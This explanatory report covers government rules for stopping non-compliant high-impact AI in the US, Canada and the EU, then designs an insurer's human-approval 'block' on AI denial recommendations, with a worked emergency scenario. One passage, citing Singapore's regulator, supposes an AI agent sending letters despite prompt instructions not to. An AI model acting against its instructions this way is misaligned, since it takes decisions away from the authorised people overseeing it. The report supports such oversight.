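After launch, the agency must monitor the software, train its operators and, where practicable, add a fail-safe. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The hospital would stop using the software to mark scans but keep the scanner. It could start using the software again once the software complied, and would have to stop permanently only if the hospital could not properly reduce the risk.

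### Ways to avoid the stop

An agency with a non-compliant system can withdraw it, bring it into line or use one of three exceptions.

| Exception | Who decides | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer | Report it to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify it again every year |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Keep the pilot small and short, and apply the minimum practices where practicable |
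| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | Publish a summary |

The chief AI officer may waive a practice only if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must assess the risk of the particular system in its setting, and may not delegate the decision to more junior officials, such as programme managers.

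An agency must notify OMB within 30 days if its chief AI officer changes or the post falls vacant, but the memorandum names no substitute. As the memorandum is worded, nobody could grant a waiver or certify a pilot during a vacancy, so a non-compliant system would have to stop. The agency head can fill the post quickly by appointing an existing official with significant expertise in AI. The memorandum does not mention acting chiefs, such as the one the Office of Personnel Management had in 2025, so an agency should record that its acting chief holds the full powers of the post. It also does not explain what happens to a waiver that is due for its yearly certification during a vacancy. The cautious reading would be to treat the waiver as expired.

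The pilot exception has no numerical limit on size or length, so an agency could postpone independent review for years by repeatedly extending a pilot. Where possible, people who may encounter the AI must be able to opt out. Agencies also disclose less about pilots, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to report whether an independent review took place only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

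A finding that a use is not high-impact is the easiest exception to obtain. It needs no yearly renewal, and an official below the chief AI officer can make it, though the chief may overrule it at any time. Agencies would therefore probably prefer it to waivers. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), from the government technology news site FedScoop, examined about 20 compliance plans that agencies published that year. Most described a process for waivers, but no agency said it had approved one, and four confirmed that they had found no use that needed one.

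### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the results, based on the agencies' replies and their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
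| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without giving a number, and listed one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information about appeals for two other uses |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet comply |
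| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, and reported one waiver |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services | Had published no updated inventory |

The best evidence that the rule works comes from Veterans Affairs, which withdrew four of the 94 uses involved. The department's high-impact uses include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The figure does not show whether the other 90 uses were reviewed well, because the department filled in the form itself. A system moved back to pre-deployment can also return to use later.

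The State Department's retirement of an AI use is weaker evidence. The use was a pilot, so it may have been exempt from the practices, and a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing. The Labor Department may have stopped several systems or very few.

The Environmental Protection Agency was apparently in breach because it had deployed a high-impact use that did not meet the requirements. An agency spokesperson told FedScoop that staff were still confirming the status of its uses and would take any corrective action needed. NASA's spokesperson said proper safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use, but NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. If NASA was already using the system, the memorandum required it to get a waiver or stop using the system until the review was finished. An official could not properly accept the risk before the review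 was finished, because the official must have the reviewer's comments when deciding.

The Department of Energy waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Officials may simply have been careful, but this was the only waiver FedScoop described, and it removed the one check by somebody outside the project.

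Five large departments had published nothing new. Department of Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse for missing a deadline everyone knew about. Agencies had also been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued an earlier version of the rule.

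A department that publishes nothing may still have complied. OMB can ask for the records, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a late inventory, and the public cannot enforce it. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories throughout the year, so current entries may differ from the April results.

### The health department's labels

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 AI uses in its 2025 inventory and marked two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* Both were still in pre-deployment. High-impact uses made up 23% of the inventory at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs.

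HHS listed another 13 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the department decided were not. Labeling all 13 high-impact would have raised the share only to about 3%, so most of the difference from other departments comes from uses that HHS never presumed to be high-impact. For example, one planned tool would give first scores to essays from nursing scholarship applicants. OMB's list includes decisions on requests for critical federal benefits, which arguably include these scholarships, but HHS did not mark the tool as presumed high-impact.

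In 2024 HHS gave four uses the Biden administration's equivalents of the high-impact label, but none was high-impact in the new inventory. One of them reads notices from border officials about children separated from their parents and extracts details such as the reason for the separation. HHS reasoned that the software only pulls out key data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That is plausible, since a caseworker still decides what to do. But if the software omits a parent's name, the caseworker may not know there is a parent to look for.

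Another of the four systems sorted reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care. According to the 2024 entry, the software would recommend which reports to handle first. A similar entry in the new inventory covers only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. If HHS removed the ranking, the rule made a risky system safer without stopping it. If HHS only changed the description, software may still be ranking reports about children without the required safeguards. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its published explanation does not make clear which of these happened.

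HHS could have asked for a waiver instead. Hundreds of these reports arrived each day, and the department blamed a staff shortage for the backlog. Switching off the software could have left more reports unread, and one of the two grounds for a waiver is an increase in the overall risk to safety. For a waiver, the chief AI officer would have had to assess the risk in writing and defend the decision again each year, whereas the finding that the use was not high-impact needed only a short explanation.

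### Relabelling or real withdrawals

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that HHS and Homeland Security appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround. He objected that the department's justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that agencies do not publish their full analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

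Agencies can have legitimate reasons to take a system off the high-impact list. One of the two uses that Energy reclassified was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office work such as drafting emails. Few people would call that a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and keeping it on the list would have taken reviewers' time away from riskier systems. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, which might also have been listed by mistake.

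The critics are right about the rule's weakest point, but the withdrawals at Veterans Affairs show that it can make an agency stop using a system. OMB's list names software that helps diagnose patients, and doctors use its output to make diagnoses, so the department would struggle to argue that the software has no significant effect. The high-impact label is much easier to dispute where software prepares information for an official who decides. A stop rule that depends on how much an output influences a person will miss many of those systems, because the agency itself describes the influence. Publishing longer reasons, with evidence of how staff use the output, would make it harder for agencies to change the label without good cause.

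### Canada's approval before launch

Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, systems at the two highest impact levels cannot launch without specific approval. In the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the deputy head (the department's top official) approves Level III systems and the Treasury Board approves Level IV systems. In the United States, OMB receives reports about agencies' uses of AI but does not approve any of them.

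The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the directive's amendment on 24 June 2025, proposed requiring approval for systems at every level. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme would approve systems at Levels I and II, and the rules for the higher levels would stay the same. The assistant deputy minister would also approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch.

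The Government of Canada describes the amendment as strengthening "senior-level accountability", which is consistent with the draft but does not confirm each detail. The final text differs from the draft in at least one place. The duty to commission expert reviews was subsection 6.3.6 in the draft, but the government's peer review guide cites it as 6.3.7. A department should therefore take its approval level from the directive in force.

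If the final version kept the draft's table, approval at the lower levels adds little scrutiny. The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme also completes the impact assessment, so she would be approving her own answers. Her name on the approval would still show whom to ask if something went wrong. At Level IV, ministers from outside the department must agree, which is a much stronger check.

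Relabelling is also harder to hide in Canada. After a significant change to a system, a department must complete a new impact assessment and publish the results, according to the Government of Canada. Critics can then compare the old and new scores and ask why the level fell. The department still answers its own questionnaire, so it can give convenient answers, though the comparison may expose them.

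Canada's directive is weaker than the American rule once a system is running. It contains no express duty to switch off a system that breaks the rules. The Treasury Board may impose any consequence that the law on government finances allows, and under the draft the Secretariat would monitor departments and recommend action. The directive also covers only systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so a department could keep running an older one without approval. OMB's practices apply to both existing and new AI.

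### When the reviewer does not exist

Both countries' rules assume that somebody is available to do the review. A provider in the EU may need a certificate from a notified body. If no national authority has designated one for its kind of AI, the provider cannot get the certificate or lawfully sell the system, even if it is safe.

Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that supervise AI and designate assessment bodies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because countries were slow to set up assessment. The postponement took effect six days before the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to start. Legislators chose to suspend the requirement rather than keep systems off the market.

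The EU had faced a similar shortage with medical devices. By October 2022 manufacturers had made about 8,100 applications for certificates under a stricter 2017 regulation, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000. In 2023 legislators gave older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk. A manufacturer qualified for the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024, signed an agreement with one by September 2024, and did not significantly change the device's design or purpose.

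That was a better way to deal with missing reviewers, because manufacturers had to join the queue to get the extra time. The AI postponement gives the same extra time to providers that have prepared carefully and those that have done nothing. A delay was justified, because providers could not prepare properly without the technical standards, which were late, and many of them will assess their own systems anyway. But legislators could still have asked providers to register their systems and publish a plan in return.

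The AI Act also has narrower remedies for a missing reviewer, each of which names a substitute or sets a time limit. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body. Such an authority may also allow a high-risk system into service for a limited time before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. If a notified body loses its designation, its sound certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another body takes responsibility for them.

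American intelligence agencies are exempt from OMB's minimum practices. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counter-terrorism programmes, is one of the few outside bodies that examine their work. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one in office. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name, though its staff can continue work it had already approved.

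No surveillance programme had to stop when the board lost its quorum, because agencies do not need the board's approval to run one. A provider that needs a notified body's certificate has a strong reason to complain when no such body exists, but an intelligence agency has no similar reason to want the board's seats filled. The people whose data the agency collects seldom know enough to complain.

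## Building the block into an organisation

A government can order an agency to switch off a system that nobody reviewed, but the organisation that runs the system has to stop individual errors, such as a wrong letter going out on a Saturday night. To do this it needs a block, meaning the records, software and people that keep an AI recommendation from taking effect until an authorised person has decided. The first step in building one is to list who may decide what.

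### The authority register

The register needs an entry for each type of decision. Two of the fictional insurer's entries might look like this in January 2027.

| | Refusing orthopaedic surgery | Approving care after an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised person | Dr Ruth Adeyemi, orthopaedic surgeon | Carla Mendes, night nurse |
| Licence expiry | 30 September 2028 | 31 May 2028 |
| Deputy | Dr Paul Brandt, orthopaedic surgeon (licence expiry 31 December 2026) | Dr Helen Ito, medical director on call |
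| Delegation ends | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Limits | No appeals against her own refusals | $20,000, or $60,000 under emergency authority |
| Default outcome | Hold a planned operation. Approve after 40 minutes if the patient is in hospital after an emergency | Pass to the deputy |

The register should name people, not departments. It should also name the company that gave them their authority, because a delegation from the parent company may have no effect if a subsidiary holds the insurance licence.

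In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma writes that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof that somebody oversees their AI. He would ask for the reviewer's name and decision authority, the event that makes her intervene, the escalation route and a record of what happened. An auditor can check each of these. Sharma is a consultant drawing on about a dozen of his own assessments, so he cannot show how common the problem is.

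Research-ethics boards have long used deputies, whom they call alternates. Under the US rules, a board needs a majority of its members present, including one whose main concerns are not scientific. In UC San Diego's example, a board with five regular members needs three. Members with a conflict of interest do not count towards the majority. Older guidance from the Office of Human Subjects Research at the US National Institutes of Health required boards to list alternates by name and to record in the minutes whenever one served. A board could not meet if alternates made up the majority.

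The University of Illinois does not let a board count an outside consultant toward its quorum. One person tracks members as they come and go and tells the chair if the quorum is lost, and the chair then stops all votes. At UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025) also requires a study to come off the agenda if no reviewer with the right background is present.

The insurer can copy the named alternates and the separate person who watches for absences, but it can't always defer a decision. A study that starts a month late usually leaves its volunteers no worse off, but a patient waiting for a decision may spend that month in pain.

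Another approach is to accept a reviewer who matches the case less closely. Medicare's quality reviewers normally need a peer of the treating clinician to refuse treatment, such as a dentist for a dentist's treatment or a doctor for a doctor's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reviewer qualifications and participation*, a doctor may take the peer's place if the reviewing organisation finds that no peer is available. This prevents a backlog, but somebody with no dental training may then refuse dental surgery. The insurer should use less closely matched reviewers only for approvals.

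### Connecting the register to the software

The insurer's tool should have no access to the system that sends denial letters. It should only be able to put a recommended denial in a queue. A separate program sends the letter after five checks:

1. The request matches a type of decision in the register.
2. The person who signed is the authorised person or the deputy.
3. Her licence and delegation were valid when she signed.
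4. The case is within her limits and she has no conflict of interest.
5. She opened the patient's file and gave a reason.

If any check fails, the letter stays in the queue and the default outcome applies.

Singapore's government launched guidance on AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after more than 60 companies had commented. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do. It advises organisations to require human approval at chosen points, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Under this advice, the insurer's agent could read a file without approval but would need approval to send a denial.

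IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, prefers fixed controls to instructions in a model's prompt, because a model told not to send letters might still send one unless it has no access to the letter system. IMDA also advises that agents' permissions should be narrow, time-limited and recorded, and that people should not give an agent more power than they have themselves. For example, a nurse who may not refuse a patient surgery should not set up an agent that does.

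When supervisors are unreachable, or an agent tries something that no policy covers, IMDA recommends "denying action by default". For an insurer, this means the program should not send the denial letter. A programmer could misread it as an instruction to deny the patient's request whenever the approval system fails, which is the opposite of what IMDA intends.

The framework's case studies include Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware blocks and records anything outside those limits. Dayos, which sells business software, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests,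 such as password resets, on its own, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the remaining 10%. These examples are useful as designs, but the companies described their own systems and gave no error rates.

### Time limits and the order of contact

The time limit on a hold has to fit the legal deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited organization determinations*, a Medicare Advantage plan must decide on an urgent operation as fast as the patient's health requires, and within 72 hours at most, so a plan that always takes 71 hours is probably breaking the rule. The insurer could send any undecided request to Dr Ito 24 hours before the deadline, and require her to find a specialist or approve it.

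The time limits are much shorter after an emergency. Once doctors have stabilised a Medicare Advantage member, the hospital may ask the plan to approve further care. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the plan must pay if it does not respond within an hour, if the hospital cannot contact it, or if it disagrees with the treating doctor and has no physician available to discuss the case. California Health & Wellness' *Learn More About New Post Stabilization Authorization Requirements* gives that Californian plan only 30 minutes, after which the care counts as authorised.

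To meet the one-hour limit, the insurer's software might page the specialist immediately, the deputy after ten minutes and an outside physicians' service after 20. If nobody has answered after 40 minutes, the night nurse would decide, which leaves 20 minutes to reach the hospital. If each of the three contacts answers 70% of the time, none will answer in about 3% of cases. That figure assumes that their absences are independent, but on a holiday weekend they may all be away. The insurer should therefore not let the specialist and her deputy take leave at the same time.

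### Emergency authority and the power to stop

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations gives everyone on an offshore oil and gas platform the authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can restart only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed, and there must be a written record of that decision. Everyone on board must know who holds that authority, including when it passes to somebody else.

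The insurer should make the same distinction between stopping and restarting. Any clerk or nurse who sees something wrong should be able to hold a letter or pause the tool's recommendations, but only a named executive should be able to switch the tool back on. During a pause, 1,200 requests a day would need manual handling, so the insurer should count the pauses and ask the reason for each one without punishing whoever paused the tool.

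On a platform, the person with ultimate authority may also take whatever action she judges most effective in an emergency. An insurer needs only a narrower emergency authority, which can name the person, the event that triggers it, the most she may approve, and who reviews the decision and by when. This authority should allow only approvals. If staff use it every week, the insurer is treating a shortage of specialists as an emergency.

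American health-privacy rules require another kind of emergency power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards*, hospitals and health insurers must have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health records in an emergency. They must also give each user a unique name or number and record activity in their systems. Emergency access to a record does not include the authority to decide, so a nurse who uses it to read a locked scan still may not refuse the operation.

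### Logs and rehearsals

The log should record who or what acted, when, under which register entry, on what evidence and for what reason. IMDA advises organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the records of failures. As Sharma notes, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for an insurer. The families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 were still seeking its internal records in 2026. An insurer should keep its logs for at least as long as a patient can sue, and longer if a patient does sue.

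The insurer should also rehearse for absences. Twice a year, it could remove Dr Adeyemi and her deputy from a test copy of the register, send in an invented request at ten o'clock on a Sunday night, and time the response. Staff should not know the date in advance, as with planted errors.

The insurer should also run one rehearsal a year without the software. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over routine work, and be unable to do it by hand when the agents fail. Clinicians who have always had a recommendation in front of them might take far longer over a file without one, and the insurer needs to find this out before it promises to return to a manual process.

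### Signs that the block is failing

Most failures leave traces in the log well before a patient complains.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Expired licence or delegation | A signature dated after the expiry date | Software removes the person on that date and warns two colleagues 60 days before |
| One approver for everything | The same name on refusals of skin treatment, heart surgery and cancer drugs | Separate entries for each speciality |
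| Shared log-in | One account active for 19 hours, or in two offices at once | A personal account for everyone, with automatic log-off |
| Approvals clustered at the end of a shift | 35 of a clinician's 60 decisions in the last 20 minutes | Fewer files, and help earlier in the day |
| Unclear names for roles | Two documents give the same person different titles | The title that the law uses, plus the person's name |
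| A hold queue that nobody watches | The oldest case gets older every day | A named owner for each shift |

None of these signs proves a failure. A clinician who makes 35 decisions in 20 minutes spends about 34 seconds on each, but she may have read the files earlier and signed the decisions together. The insurer can check when she opened the files. The number of waiting cases is a poor measure of the queue, because ten cases that have each waited an hour count the same as ten that have waited a month.

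Relying on a single approver may also breach the insurer's contract with its AI provider. An orthopaedic surgeon, for example, would struggle to meet Anthropic's competence test for a decision on a cancer drug. Unclear titles cause problems when somebody challenges a decision. If the delegation names a "chief clinical officer" but the insurer has only a "medical director", a patient's lawyer will ask whether anyone had the authority to make the decision.

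### One Saturday night

On Saturday 23 January 2027, a 71-year-old Medicare Advantage member breaks her ankle. Hospital doctors set the bone and splint it. The surgeon wants to admit her and fix the ankle with a plate and screws on Sunday morning, which would cost $31,000. The insurer's counsel has already extended her sign-off on the tool to Medicare Advantage members.

The request arrives at 21:04, so the insurer has until 22:04 to answer. A minute later the tool recommends refusal, because the first X-ray report describes a break that a cast could treat. Only an orthopaedic specialist may refuse the operation, so the release program holds the recommendation and pages Dr Adeyemi and the night nurse, Mendes.

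Dr Adeyemi is on an overnight flight. At 21:15 the program moves on to her deputy, Dr Brandt, but skips him because his licence expired on 31 December. Mendes phones him in case the register is out of date. He says he posted his renewal form last week and offers to look at the file and sign now. She checks the state medical board's website, which still lists his licence as expired, and declines. Dr Brandt knows more about ankles than anyone else she can reach, but Medicare requires a "current and unrestricted license", according to FindLaw.

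The outside physicians' service has no orthopaedic surgeon available until eight the next morning. Dr Ito, the medical director, has a valid licence and is awake, but she is a kidney specialist and is not authorised in the register to refuse orthopaedic surgery. Mendes uses the remaining time to ask the hospital for anything missing from the file. It sends a CT report that mentions joint damage. Mendes can't judge whether the damage makes surgery necessary, so she attaches the report.

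At 21:44 her emergency authority begins, and she approves the admission and the operation. Without it she could have approved no more than $20,000. She phones the hospital with an approval number at 21:49, 15 minutes before the time limit.

| Time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 21:04 | Hospital | Requests admission and ankle surgery after emergency care. Limit 22:04 |
| 21:05 | Tool, version 3.2 | Recommends refusal, based on first X-ray report |
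| 21:05 | Release program | Holds recommendation. Pages Adeyemi and Mendes |
| 21:15 | Release program | No answer from Adeyemi. Skips Brandt, licence expired 31 December 2026 |
| 21:22 | Mendes | Confirms expiry on state website. Declines Brandt's offer to sign |
| 21:26 | Mendes | Outside service has no orthopaedic surgeon before Sunday 08:00 |
| 21:38 | Hospital | Sends CT report at Mendes's request |
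| 21:44 | Mendes | Approves $31,000 under emergency authority, because nobody who may refuse is available |
| 21:49 | Mendes | Gives hospital the approval number by phone |
| Mon 09:10 | Adeyemi | Would have refused on the file at 21:05 and approved on the file at 21:38. Approval stands |
| Mon 11:30 | Ito | Finds that the warning about Brandt's licence went to a manager who had left. Appoints second deputy |

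Dr Ito also checks whether Dr Brandt signed any refusals after 31 December. He did not, because the program had removed him automatically.

For a planned operation, the right outcome would have been a hold. An urgent request would have been due by 21:04 on Tuesday, and Dr Adeyemi was back 36 hours after the request arrived. Under a plan with the 30-minute limit, the operation would have counted as authorised at 21:34, ten minutes before Mendes could act, so the insurer needs a faster schedule for patients in those plans.

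### Who is liable

Suppose the program had checked only passwords, and Dr Brandt had refused the operation at 21:17. The insurer would have broken Medicare's rule on reviewers, and Medicare could penalise it. Dr Brandt would have to explain himself to the medical board. The company that built the release program might owe the insurer money under their contract. The AI provider would probably owe nothing. Anthropic, for example, makes customers responsible for what their agents do through connected systems.

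A patient injured by the refusal might have more trouble. In Wickline v. State of California (1986), the state's Medicaid programme had approved four of the eight extra hospital days a doctor requested. The patient went home and later lost her leg. The appeal court did not hold the state liable, because her doctors had decided to discharge her without protesting. But the court warned that a payer could be liable if a defect in its cost controls leads to a medically wrong decision. A block that lets through a refusal not made by a licensed reviewer looks like such a defect.

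Federal law removes much of this protection. In Aetna Health v. Davila (2004), the US Supreme Court stopped members of employers' health plans from suing under state law over refusals that they said had injured them. Members can usually recover the cost of the treatment but not damages for the injury. Medicare Advantage members face similar obstacles, so regulators' checks on the block matter more.

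If the block holds too long, the insurer normally pays. After an emergency, it must pay for care once the hour has passed. It must also cover care that keeps the patient stable during that hour, according to an appeals decision published by HHS. *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited coverage determinations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a Medicare drug plan that misses its deadline for an urgent request to send the case to the independent reviewer within 24 hours, without waiting for an appeal.

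California's Civil Code goes further and lets health plan members sue for substantial harm caused by a delay, though federal law blocks many of these claims too. The treating doctor's duty to the patient also continues while the insurer has yet to respond, so a surgeon who makes an urgent case wait for an approval number may herself be held responsible for the harm.

Mendes would face little legal risk for following the register, but she might not know that at 21:44 on a Saturday. If she thinks the insurer could blame her for a $31,000 approval, her safest course is to do nothing and let the hour run out. The insurer should promise in writing to defend any employee who uses emergency authority within its limits and to cover their costs.
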